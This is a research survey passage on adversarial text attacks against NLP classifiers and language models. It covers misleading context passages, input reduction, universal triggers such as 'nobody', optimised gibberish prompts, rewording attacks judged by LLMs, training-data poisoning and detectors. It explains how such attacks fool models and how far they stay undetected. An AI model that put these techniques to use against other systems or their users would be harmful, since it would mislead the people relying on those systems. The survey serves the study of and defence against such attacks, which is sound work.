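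Training still helps, as it did for BiDAF, but the results depend on the training method. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that documents that lacked the answer cut its language model's scores by 30–40%, and that training on questions with irrelevant documents reduced the loss to 10%. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, on worked examples with distractors, its average score with question-like distractors fell from 24.6 to 16.7. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the score to 31.5, and adding a reward for identifying the useful information in the prompt raised it to 33.4.

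### False text and false questions

AddSent adds a distracting sentence that doesn't contradict the correct answer, which is still in the passage. Some recent tests instead supply a false passage, so the model can be right only if it learned the correct answer in training and gives that answer despite the text.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, did this with news questions. On events before the models' training cutoff, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 42.7% of the time and o4-mini 33.9%, while three other models did so about 80% of the time. The prompt had told them to settle conflicts by giving the answer they believed correct. A second prompt asked them to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or decline. This raised the rates to 74.8% for GPT-5.1 and 87.0% for o4-mini. GPT-5.1's score with true passages also fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost always because it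 declined to answer.

The instruction to answer from the passage caused the harm. In a separate comparison on 902 recent questions, models adopted more false answers when the prompt gave the passage priority without asking for a check, and fewer when the check was added. A prompt that warned of misleading passages and gave priority to the model's own knowledge restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking prompt had displaced. This warning prompt can't help much with events the model knows nothing about. On those, the models adopted 72% to 94% of the false answers under the first prompt, as a person with no other source might.

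Conflicting sources are also still a problem. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.1 lost 23% to 63% of its score, depending on the setting, when the evidence conflicted. The older GPT-4o lost 20% to 62%, so the newer model handled conflict no better.

The false detail can also be in the question. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) changed a name, date or other detail in questions about real news events. Four leading chatbots had answered 88% to 96% of the ordinary questions correctly. On the altered questions, Grok 4 still scored 70%, but GPT-5 scored 19%, close to the 17% expected from guessing among six options. A model that answers an altered question as if it were unchanged is overstable in Jia and Liang's sense.

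## What adversarial text reveals about a model

Many researchers treat an adversarial example as an explanation as well as an attack. The survey *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022) presents them as a way to learn which type of edit changes a model's output, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) includes them among methods for explaining a trained model.

The claim that adversarial text reveals something about a model has three premises: the text shows something the model relies on, the model relies on it in general and not just for one input, and people can say what it is. A single example rarely establishes all three. For example, Sato and colleagues flipped the label of one film review by changing "this" to "that", but this doesn't show that the model treats "that" as praise everywhere.

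### Removing the words that seem not to matter

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) studied what a model relies on by removing the words it seemed not to need. They defined the importance of word $x_i$ in a text $x$ as

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

where $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to its original prediction $y$, and $x_{-i}$ is the text without that word. To save time, they estimated this difference with the gradient, much as HotFlip does for swaps. Their method, input reduction, removes an unimportant word, recalculates the scores and repeats this for as long as the prediction stays the same.

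"Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult" describes removing the least important words from an input, one at a time, for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. The words that remain can be different from the ones a person would point to as important. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still selected the right answer from the passage, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

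Feng and colleagues reduced SQuAD questions, the second sentences of SNLI pairs and questions about images. Reduction shortened the SNLI sentences from an average of about eight words to 1.5. Crowd workers then tried the same tasks with either the full texts or the fragments. The table also shows the results after a remedy that Feng and colleagues proposed. The scores are F1 for SQuAD and accuracy for the other tasks, and the SNLI lengths are averages over all three labels.

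| Task | Words left | Words left after remedy | People, full text | People, fragments | People, fragments after remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 5.0 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.5 | 2.2 | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neutral | 1.5 | 2.2 | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 1.5 | 2.2 | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| Questions about images | 2.3 | 2.9 | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

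People also saw each fragment beside one of the same length made by deleting words at random. They preferred the fragment from input reduction only 42% to 62% of the time, depending on the task.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the fragments lack the information to support any label, which is a little too strong for SNLI. If the fragments carried no information, people's answers would not depend on the true label, and the three SNLI accuracies would add up to about 100%. They add up to 141%, compared with 208% for the full sentences, so even one or two words gave people some information about the label.

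The model's confidence is still unjustified in many cases. One SQuAD passage describes where the Panthers and the Broncos each practised before the Super Bowl. Input reduction removed "Broncos" first from a question about where the Broncos practised. A person could no longer tell which team the question was about, but the model gave the same answer just as confidently. This fault is called overstability, and Jia and Liang exposed it with distractor sentences.

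Input reduction therefore shows that a fragment of the question is enough to produce the prediction, but not that the same words produced it in the full question. With only "did" left, the model probably gave the same answer because the passage contained one obvious candidate and the question was hardly needed, not because the model has a special use for "did".

The remedy is to train the model to be uncertain about fragments. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned each model to maximise

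$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde x} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde x)\big)$$

where the $\tilde x$ are reduced training examples, $H$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when all answers are equally likely, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The Tesla question then shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts didn't help, so the choice of fragments mattered. The benefit was clear for SQuAD and small for SNLI.

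Feng and colleagues also gave 150 reduced SNLI sentences to a network with a different architecture, and it made the same prediction as the first network 81.3% of the time. Both networks had probably learned the same patterns from the same data.

### The same words on every input

A more direct way to find general habits is to search for words that change the prediction on every input. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a short string $t$ that minimises the average loss for a chosen wrong label $\tilde y$:

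$$\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_x \big[ L(\tilde y, f(t; x)) \big]$$

Here $t; x$ is the text $x$ with the string $t$ placed in front of it. The search uses the HotFlip score but averages the gradient over a batch of texts so the chosen words work on all of them.

Wallace and colleagues first attacked an LSTM that classifies sentences from film reviews, without using words that express sentiment. Putting the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of favourable sentences lowered accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. This shows a general weakness in the model, but it is hard to say what it is. The words may have appeared mostly in unfavourable reviews, but Wallace and colleagues traced causes only for their inference and reading models. Later work, such as *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020), produced triggers that look natural, mainly to show that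 attacks can be harder to detect. The effects of these triggers are no easier to explain.

The SNLI results are much easier to explain. Adding the single word "nobody" to the front of the second sentence lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from about 90% to 0.5% or less. This happened on three models, one of which had played no part in the search. To find the cause, Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word $w$ goes with each label $y$ in the training data, using pointwise mutual information:

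$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{p(w, y)}{p(w)\,p(y)}$$

If a third of all pairs are contradictions, but 90% of the pairs with a certain word are, the ratio is 2.7 and the PMI is about 1. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction. Crowd workers could easily contradict a caption by saying that nobody was doing something.

Wallace and colleagues then reversed the test by taking words with high PMI from the data, without any search, and putting them in front of entailment sentences. One model's accuracy fell to 2.3% with "no" and 1.5% with "tv". This is stronger evidence than the triggers alone, because a statistic of the training data predicted which words would fool the model. "Nobody" and "no" can reasonably change what a sentence means, but it is hard to see how "tv" would turn an entailment into a contradiction.

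The triggers were much worse at changing other labels to entailment. On contradiction pairs, they lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 points on average. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't increase that overlap for every pair.

For SQuAD, researchers chose a false answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and searched for surrounding words that would make the model select it. The resulting trigger for "where" succeeded on 46.7% of questions. When they replaced only "new york" with "los angeles", it succeeded on 49.2%, so the attack did not depend on the particular city. When they cut each question down to its question word, the triggers for "who", "when" and "where" succeeded every time. The model was evidently selecting text that matched the type of answer the question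 word called for.

But this does not explain why the search selected those surrounding words. Some of them, such as "because" for "why" questions, often appear near real answers, while others rarely or never do. Triggers built only from words with high PMI worked little better than the false answer alone.

Many of the SQuAD triggers also failed on other models. The "where" trigger succeeded on only 5.9% to 9.4% of questions for three models not used to create it. Removing any word from a trigger made it less effective on the model it was designed for, but removing some words from the "why" trigger raised its success on another model from 49.7% to 72.9%. Those words had apparently helped only because of quirks in the first model. A trigger that works on a single model may reflect little more than that model's weights, so it is useful to check an explanation by testing the trigger on other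 architectures. Success across architectures probably reflects the data the models share.

### Rules that people can check

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, looked for bugs that a developer could describe and fix. Their method paraphrases each sentence by translating it into Portuguese and French and back, and keeps paraphrases that change a correct prediction. It then turns each change into a search-and-replace rule, which can include parts of speech. For example, one rule replaces "What" with "Which" before a noun. The method discards rules that often alter the meaning and picks a small set that covers as many errors as possible with little overlap. It needs only the model's predictions, not its gradients.

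For a SQuAD model, contracting "What is" to "What's" changed 2% of correct predictions, and adding a second question mark changed 3%. For a model that answers questions about images, replacing "What" with "Which" before a noun changed 3.9%, because every question in its training data began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How".

Some rules are harder to interpret. In a sentiment classifier, replacing "movie" with "film" changed 2% of correct predictions. In both published examples the prediction went from negative to positive, and the reverse swap changed predictions from positive to negative, which suggests that the classifier treated "film" as slightly more favourable. Replacing "this" with "that", which also fooled the LSTM of Sato and colleagues, changed 1%. But it changed one prediction from negative to positive and one from positive to negative, so we can't say that the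 model simply treats "that" as praise. The classifier also used pairs of neighbouring words, so the effect of "that" probably depends on the word beside it.

To test whether people could find such bugs unaided, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 26 people who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or language processing. The rules these experts wrote changed 3.0% of correct predictions on the image questions and 3.3% on sentiment. The generated rules they accepted as preserving meaning changed 14.2% and 10.9%, and checking them took less time than writing new ones. The checking was necessary because the experts rejected many rules, such as one that replaced "on" with "in", and on average accepted fewer than 9 of 20 for the image questions.

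Ribeiro and colleagues then applied the most widely accepted rules to the training data and retrained the models. The share of correct predictions that these rules could change fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for image questions and from 12.6% to 3.4% for sentiment, while ordinary error rates changed by about one point. The "Which" rule meets all three premises: it puts a general failure into words, has a known cause in the data, and was among the rules used in the successful repair. However, it covers only a few percent of predictions and doesn't explain how the model gets the others right.

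### Explanations that change while the prediction stays the same

Heatmaps are a common way to explain a single prediction, colouring each word by its estimated importance. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) showed that small perturbations to images can change such explanations without changing the prediction.

This is possible because a prediction can stay almost constant while its gradient changes completely. For example, the function $0.01 \sin(100x)$ has a value of 0 and a slope of 1 at $x = 0$. At $x = 0.0314$, its value is again about 0, but its slope is −1. Someone using the slope to explain the output would conclude that increasing $x$ raises it at the first point and lowers it at the second.

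Feng and colleagues saw this happen in text without trying to cause it. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, one step of input reduction removed a single supposedly unimportant word, and "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important.

Other researchers deliberately attacked the explanation. The algorithm in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) searches for replacements for a text's important words that change the explanation most without changing the predicted label. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) reports that a similar attack considerably changed the results of widely used explanation methods on five datasets, with six model architectures for each.

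Explanations could be fragile because of the explanation method or because of the model. *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy* (2022) examined LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. It found LIME's calculation stable and concluded that the classifier was the main source of the fragility. If that holds more widely, a better explanation method would not be enough to make explanations stable.

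Retraining can change an explanation too. The remedy of Feng and colleagues produced pairs of models that had nearly the same accuracy but reduced the same question to different fragments. Each fragment may be a correct explanation of its own model, but a developer who retrains a classifier can't assume that the old explanation still applies, even if the test score is the same.

One advantage of adversarial text over a heatmap is that anyone can make the edit, run the model and confirm that the prediction changes. The reason people infer for that change is still uncertain.

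### Gibberish that language models respond to

Searches for effective prompts often produce text that no person would write. Researchers disagree about whether this text carries meaning that language models can use or works by accident.

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) collected 100 of a model's responses to an ordinary prompt, then searched for another string that made those responses as likely as possible. The best strings were mostly unreadable, but they reproduced the original prompt's effect more closely than GPT-4's attempts to guess the prompt. Many also worked on other models. Of 100 strings optimised for Vicuna, an open model from 2023, GPT-4 gave the top rating to 75 on Gemini Pro and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku.

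Some of the strings can be partly explained by the words they share with the original prompt. The one for "Name two ways to aerate soil" still contains "aerate soil" and "ways". GPT-4's guess, "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", is fluent but asks a different question, so it is unsurprising that the garbled text imitates the original better.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make the most direct case that unreadable text can carry meaning models can use, in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*. They shuffled the words of a text, inserted stray characters, and then swapped tokens until two open models could translate the result back into the original. They then asked models ordinary questions about the unreadable text. One set of texts contained invented facts, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and the other contained simple arithmetic problems. The table gives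 accuracy for models that were not used to choose the tokens.

| Text given to the model | Invented facts, average of five models | Invented facts, GPT-4o | Arithmetic, average of five models | Arithmetic, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 98% | 88% | 95% |
| Shuffled, with stray characters | 54% | 61% | 27% | 25% |
| Unreadable text from the search | 80% | 88% | 54% | 53% |

On both tasks, accuracy was about 26 points higher with the text found by the search than with shuffled words, so the search added something the models could use. But the models could answer more than half of the questions about invented facts from shuffled words alone. Duan and colleagues also found that the most important tokens mostly came from the original text, and that performance was much worse when the search could not use them. The models were therefore mainly picking out familiar words and working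 out how they fit together, which a patient person might also be able to do to some extent.

The argument that such prompts work by accident rests on how easily they break. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, searched for 20-token prompts that would make a model produce an exact sentence, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. Removing or replacing a single token made more than 70% of the successful prompts fail. For Llama 2 models, removing the punctuation made 97% fail. However, the prompts were not random, since those for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", which never appeared in the sentences themselves.

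The two groups searched for different things, which may explain much of their disagreement. Duan and colleagues selected strings that preserved a text's content across two models and several tasks, so it makes sense that the strings carried meaning and transferred. Cherepanova and Zou selected strings that produced one exact output from one model. Their search did not reward stability, and a response that differed from the target by a single word counted as a failure.

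Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined individual tokens in 208 ten-token prompts for Pythia-6.9B, an open model from 2023. About 20% of the tokens could be removed without changing the output. The last token was nearly always essential, and it usually led into the output as naturally as it would in ordinary text. Some of the others were fillers, which many unrelated tokens could replace. The rest were keywords, which only a few related tokens could replace, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". In one garbled prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the output from a statement about the largest city in Arizona to one about the largest city in Canada.

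These findings seem to conflict with an experiment by Melamed and colleagues, who replaced tokens with a placeholder for unknown text. This disrupted the unreadable prompts more than ordinary ones, which suggested that even the strange tokens mattered. But they tried only one replacement, while Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000. It may be possible to replace a filler token with other ordinary tokens, but not with the placeholder.

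Rakotonirina and colleagues also asked whether people can tell which tokens matter. The four researchers labelled the tokens themselves while looking at the model's output. Tokens they marked as important had a median of 2 possible replacements, compared with 15 for the others. People can therefore partly explain such a prompt after seeing the output, which is easier than predicting the output.

Ordinary prompts had similar properties. On average, 61% of their tokens could be removed without changing the output, often leaving a list of words that looked machine-made. This is input reduction applied to a newer kind of model, and the result suggests that gibberish exploits the way models process all text. Still, models do not process optimised and natural prompts identically. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) clearly distinguished the two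 using a small part of a model's internal activity.

The strange appearance may come mostly from the search. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, point out that the usual method looks for a prompt $q$ that makes the answer $a$ likely, without considering whether anyone would write $q$. They minimise

$$-\log P(a \mid q) - \log P(q)$$

where the second term penalises improbable text. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about $6 \times 10^{44}$ ten-token strings, and only a tiny fraction of them are readable. If many strings produce the answer, a search that ignores $P(q)$ will almost certainly find an unreadable one.

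On 371 questions and answers, with a small Llama model, their method found much more fluent prompts than competing methods did. These prompts made the answer only slightly less likely than the real questions did. But the search started from a fluent question written by a second model, while the competing methods in this comparison started from random tokens. One of them used the same penalty and still produced less readable prompts, so the starting point or the search method must account for part of the improvement.

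## Whether the altered text keeps its label and meaning

Attack programs use similarity scores in place of people's judgement of whether the original label still fits an altered text. To test those scores, researchers have to ask people, and they can ask about four different properties.

A text keeps its label, and is called valid, if readers would give it the same label as the original. It keeps its meaning if readers agree that the two texts mean the same. It is grammatical if the alteration introduces no errors, and natural if readers do not suspect that a machine altered it. A change can pass one of these tests and fail another:

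| Change | Keeps | Loses |
|---|---|---|
| "why" to "wherefore", when the task is to date the English | meaning | label |
| "soccer" to "tennis" in a sports report, when the task is to sort news by topic | label | meaning |
| "Shall I compare thee" to "Shall I compares thee" | meaning | grammar |
| "Shall I compare thee" to "Am I gonna compare thee" | meaning | naturalness |

All the examples except the tennis one come from Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They sort the rules that attacks follow into four constraints: semantics (the meaning stays the same), grammaticality, overlap (the two texts share most of their characters or words) and non-suspicion (another name for naturalness). They leave out label preservation because they expect a text that keeps its meaning to keep its label too. They give "wherefore" as an exception,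 where the meaning survives but the label changes. In practice, it is common for an altered text to keep its label and lose its meaning.

### How readers rated two attacks

Morris and colleagues examined TextFooler, which replaces the most influential words one at a time, and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues. For each attack and dataset, they randomly chose 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier. Ten crowd workers compared each altered text with its original and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The pass mark was an average of 4 ("agree").

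TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. Earlier studies had reported better results, but they often asked how similar the two texts were. Two texts that share nearly all their words look similar even if a single changed word reverses the meaning. TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors people hardly ever make. One such error, a wrong verb form as in "i can't compares", occurred 328 times in about 3,100 altered texts and 25 times in the originals.

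To test naturalness, they showed workers a shuffled mix of original and altered Rotten Tomatoes snippets and asked which ones a computer had altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 57% of the altered snippets and mistook 19% of the originals for altered ones.

### Stricter thresholds

TextFooler accepts a replacement word if the cosine similarity of the two word vectors is at least 0.5, which allows an angle of up to 60°. Morris and colleagues looked for thresholds that match people's judgement. They chose 0.9 for words, an angle of 26°, after workers had rated pairs of words. For whole sentences, they generated texts at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99, and workers agreed on average that the meaning survived at 0.98, or about 11°.

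They added both thresholds and the grammar checker to TextFooler, left its search unchanged, and attacked BERT again.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, TextFooler | Meaning rating, stricter rules | Attack success, TextFooler | Attack success, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

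Workers were also worse at spotting the new texts, with 58.8% accuracy instead of 69.2%. In one genuine adversarial example that met the stricter rules, changing "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" turned BERT's prediction from negative to positive.

Of the three rules, the word threshold reduced the attack's success the most. Removing it alone let the attack succeed on 87.1% of IMDB reviews, compared with 45.0% without the sentence threshold and 15.0% without the grammar checker. On the short Rotten Tomatoes snippets, removing the word threshold raised success only to 52.9%. A sentence vector is probably a weak safeguard for long reviews because changing a few words barely alters it.

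The share of these texts that have a valid adversarial version may be higher than the 5% to 14% success rates, because a threshold strict enough to make the average text acceptable will also reject some good replacements that score low.

Stricter rules also yield fewer examples for training. From 9,595 Rotten Tomatoes snippets, TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the stricter version produced only 825. Adding TextFooler's examples to the training data slightly lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary text, and adding the stricter version's slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust.

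### Looser rules and higher success rates

TextFooler's published success rates were higher than the genetic attack's, but it also follows looser rules. According to Morris and colleagues, TextFooler requires a word similarity of 0.5, while the genetic attack requires 0.75. To separate the effect of the search method from that of the rules, they ran both searches under the same rules on 1,000 Rotten Tomatoes snippets.

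| Search | Success under TextFooler's rules | Success under stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% | 10.6% |
| Genetic | 95.0% | 12.0% |

The genetic search is slightly better under both sets of rules. TextFooler had appeared better because it accepts replacements that the genetic attack rejects. Changing the search moves the success rate by at most four points, while changing the rules moves it by more than 80. TextFooler's advantage is speed, since the genetic search needs over 40 times as many queries.

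### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger survey. They used nine word-substitution attacks against sentiment classifiers based on DistilBERT, on texts of up to 50 words from IMDB, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. Each of the 378 participants first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time and in random order. They labelled each text as positive or negative, rated how clear it was, and judged whether a computer had altered it. The participants later compared four more altered texts with their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well each kept the original meaning.

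Participants gave the official label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. They therefore disagreed with the official label on about one in nine originals, and the alterations lowered agreement by a further 17 percentage points. Participants thought that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals.

| Attack | Type | Correct label | Judged to be altered | Meaning kept (1 to 4) |
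|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | masked model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | masked model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| BERT-ATTACK | masked model | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | evolutionary search | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| Genetic, faster version | evolutionary search | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| IGA | evolutionary search | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| PWWS | word by word | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
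| TextFooler | word by word | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Kuleshov | word by word | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |

BAE and CLARE preserved the original label least often. With two possible labels, 55.4% is close to guessing. Both attacks take their replacements from a masked language model, which can suggest a word with the opposite meaning. Their texts looked less suspicious than most, so an attack can produce fairly natural text that is no longer a valid test. BERT-ATTACK had looked slightly stronger than TextFooler against BERT on IMDB and AG News, but it preserved the label less often than TextFooler did.

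Differences in how many words each attack changed weaken the comparison between them. Dyrmishi and colleagues spread their sample across texts with few and many changes, up to 40% of the words, but the faster genetic attack and IGA never change more than 20%. More than three-quarters of the judgements on TextFooler were of texts with over a fifth of their words changed, which is more than the attack needed on average in the original experiments on Rotten Tomatoes. Readers found heavily changed texts more suspicious and less faithful in meaning, so the survey probably makes TextFooler look worse on these two measures than it would in ordinary use. The number of changes had no clear effect on whether readers chose the correct label.

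One finding about grammar looks like the result of a coding error. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people suspected 44.6% of the texts in which they saw grammatical errors, but 73.0% of those in which they saw none. They also report that readers saw fewer errors in texts with more changes. However, the questionnaire asked whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so a "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, that would explain both results. It would also explain why CLARE had the most errors when readers saw its texts alone but added the fewest when they compared the texts with the originals. This survey is therefore not reliable evidence that grammar doesn't matter for naturalness.

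Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they found unclear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear.

### The right label and the wrong meaning

TextFooler's altered texts scored 85.9% on labels, only three points below the original texts, but they failed the meaning test of Morris and colleagues. Both results can hold because the readers were doing different tasks. When judging the label, they saw only the altered text and chose between positive and negative, and one remaining word of praise or blame can be enough to decide that. They judged meaning with both versions in front of them, so they could notice every distortion.

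For example, TextFooler replaced a review's "clever bits" with "clever smithereens". This changed the meaning, but the phrase still counts in the film's favour. Dyrmishi and colleagues also found this gap between label and meaning in their survey, where TextFooler's texts scored 2.47 out of 4 for meaning, between "somehow" and "almost" preserved.

The stricter rules that cut attack success from 85.0% to 13.9% exclude texts whose correct label changed, but also many odd or inaccurate texts that kept their label and that the classifier got wrong. The second group still count as adversarial examples, which need only keep the correct label, and most of TextFooler's texts seem to do so. In some of its successes, however, the label did change. TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" in a lukewarm review, and BERT's new answer, "positive", is at least defensible.

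### Attackers who do not need natural text

Naturalness is harder to justify as a requirement. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that realistic attacks often don't need it. Someone trying to get abuse past a filter needs the victim to understand the insult, but the spelling or wording can look strange. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about illegally shared documents, whose readers know about the alterations and don't mind them.

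In other cases, the attack fails if a human reader becomes suspicious. A phishing email has to pass the spam filter and then persuade its recipient, and fake reviews have to convince customers. A plagiarised essay that fools the checker but is full of grammatical errors may still make the teacher suspicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on who is attacking what, and ask researchers to state this for each attack.

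The attacker nearly always needs to keep the harmful content, whatever the altered text looks like. If the message is no longer abusive, the filter is right to let it through. Altered text must therefore keep its label to count as adversarial, but it needs to look natural only under some threat models.

### Measuring suspicion

How often people notice an alteration depends heavily on how researchers ask. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) replaced the yes-or-no question with a scale in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, from 1 (very confident that a human wrote the text unaided) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). They used Rotten Tomatoes snippets and four attacks on BERT, one of which makes typing errors.

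The originals had an average score of 2.05 and the altered texts 2.42. TextFooler's texts averaged 2.24, and their difference from the originals fell just short of statistical significance. If we count scores of 4 and 5 as "altered", readers caught only 21% of TextFooler's texts and wrongly suspected 17% of the originals. Morris and colleagues had found 57% and 19% with the same attack on the same dataset. The scale may explain part of the difference, since a reader with a slight doubt can choose 2, but the two studies also used different workers and texts. Agreement between readers was also low. Of 315 texts that three people rated, only 43 got the same score from all three.

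Tonni and colleagues also compared the suspicion ratings with eleven automatic measures of how closely the altered text matches the original. The correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.02, so a high similarity score barely predicts whether a reader will be suspicious. They then trained a model to predict suspicion, and its predictions correlated at 0.52 with people's ratings of new texts. When they made TextFooler reject texts with a high predicted suspicion score, readers preferred the new version in 18 of 23 pairs. The sample was small, and the researchers had picked texts for which TextFooler's first version had a high predicted score.

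Other recent work finds similar gaps between automatic measures and people's judgements. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) studies attackers who plant reworded examples in a classifier's training data. It finds no strong correlation between people's judgements and two common similarity scores, one of which comes from the sentence encoder that TextFooler uses. The same problem arises with images when attackers can make changes outside a small norm ball. In *SCOOTER* (2025), the measure that best matched people's judgements of such images rarely had a correlation above 0.3.

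Readers may also notice fewer alterations in long documents. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers. Readers had trouble finding synonym swaps in the papers, even after being told that the text had been altered. Readers in the earlier surveys judged single snippets of a few dozen words at most, where an odd word is much easier to see. The attacks in those surveys also predate fluent chatbots. In a later blog post, *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, Dyrmishi warns that text from large language models may arouse far less suspicion.

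### Language models as judges of equivalence

Having people check every altered text is slow, so researchers now often use a language model instead. They can tell a language model what counts as a difference, which they can't do with a similarity score. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) shows why this matters with the question "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" Replacing 2p with 3p gives a very similar question with a different answer. "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" is equivalent to the original, although it looks quite different.

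One attack rewords multiple-choice questions until a model answers wrongly. One language model proposes rewordings, and another, GPT-4.1-Mini, accepts a rewording only if each version implies the other, nothing is added or left out, and the meaning and the correct answer stay the same. With up to 30 attempts per question, the attack made Qwen-2.5-7B give a wrong answer with a faulty explanation on 36.9% of questions, compared with 10.2% for the original wording.

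Two people then judged a sample of the same pairs. The checker had accepted every pair that either person accepted, but it was too generous: the first person rejected 23% of the pairs it accepted, and the second rejected 32%. A common measure of agreement between judges is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance. The checker agreed with the first person on 86.5% of pairs. Chance would give about 49%, so kappa is $(0.865 - 0.49)/(1 - 0.49)$, or about 0.74. With the second person it was 0.63.

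Liang and colleagues report that their attack makes almost no errors of equivalence. But they measure these errors with the same model that filters the rewordings, so a low error rate is almost guaranteed. The human check suggests that a quarter or more of the accepted rewordings may not be equivalent. The share could be higher still among successful attacks, because a search for rewordings that cause errors in the attacked model will tend to find those that changed the question but passed the filter. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) had already run attacks directly on the constraints.

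People don't fully agree on equivalence either. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and a language model judged 150 altered texts for equivalence. Kappa was 0.63 between the two people, and 0.68 and 0.64 between the model and each of them. By this measure the model was as good a judge as a second person, and improving on it would require a clearer definition of equivalence as much as a better model.

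In a related test in *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), language models grouped five answers by meaning and derived a score from the groups. The score matched people's exactly in 66% of cases and came within one point in 91%. The reported kappa of 0.79 is weighted to penalise near misses only lightly, so it isn't comparable with the figures above. Such small disagreements matter little for an average over many texts, but they matter more for an attack, where a single wrong acceptance counts as a success.

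### Finding the replaced words by machine

Even if no reader notices a replacement, a program may. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, use ELECTRA, a transformer whose original training task was to spot words that another model had replaced. For each token in a text, ELECTRA gives a probability that it is a replacement. The detector hides the five most suspicious tokens and has the classifier read the text again. Its score is

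$$S = \big(f(x)_c - f(x^m)_c\big)^2$$

where $c$ is the label the classifier first predicted, $f(x)_c$ its confidence in that label, and $f(x^m)_c$ its confidence once the tokens are hidden. The detector raises an alarm if $S$ exceeds 0.09, which corresponds to a shift in confidence of 0.3.

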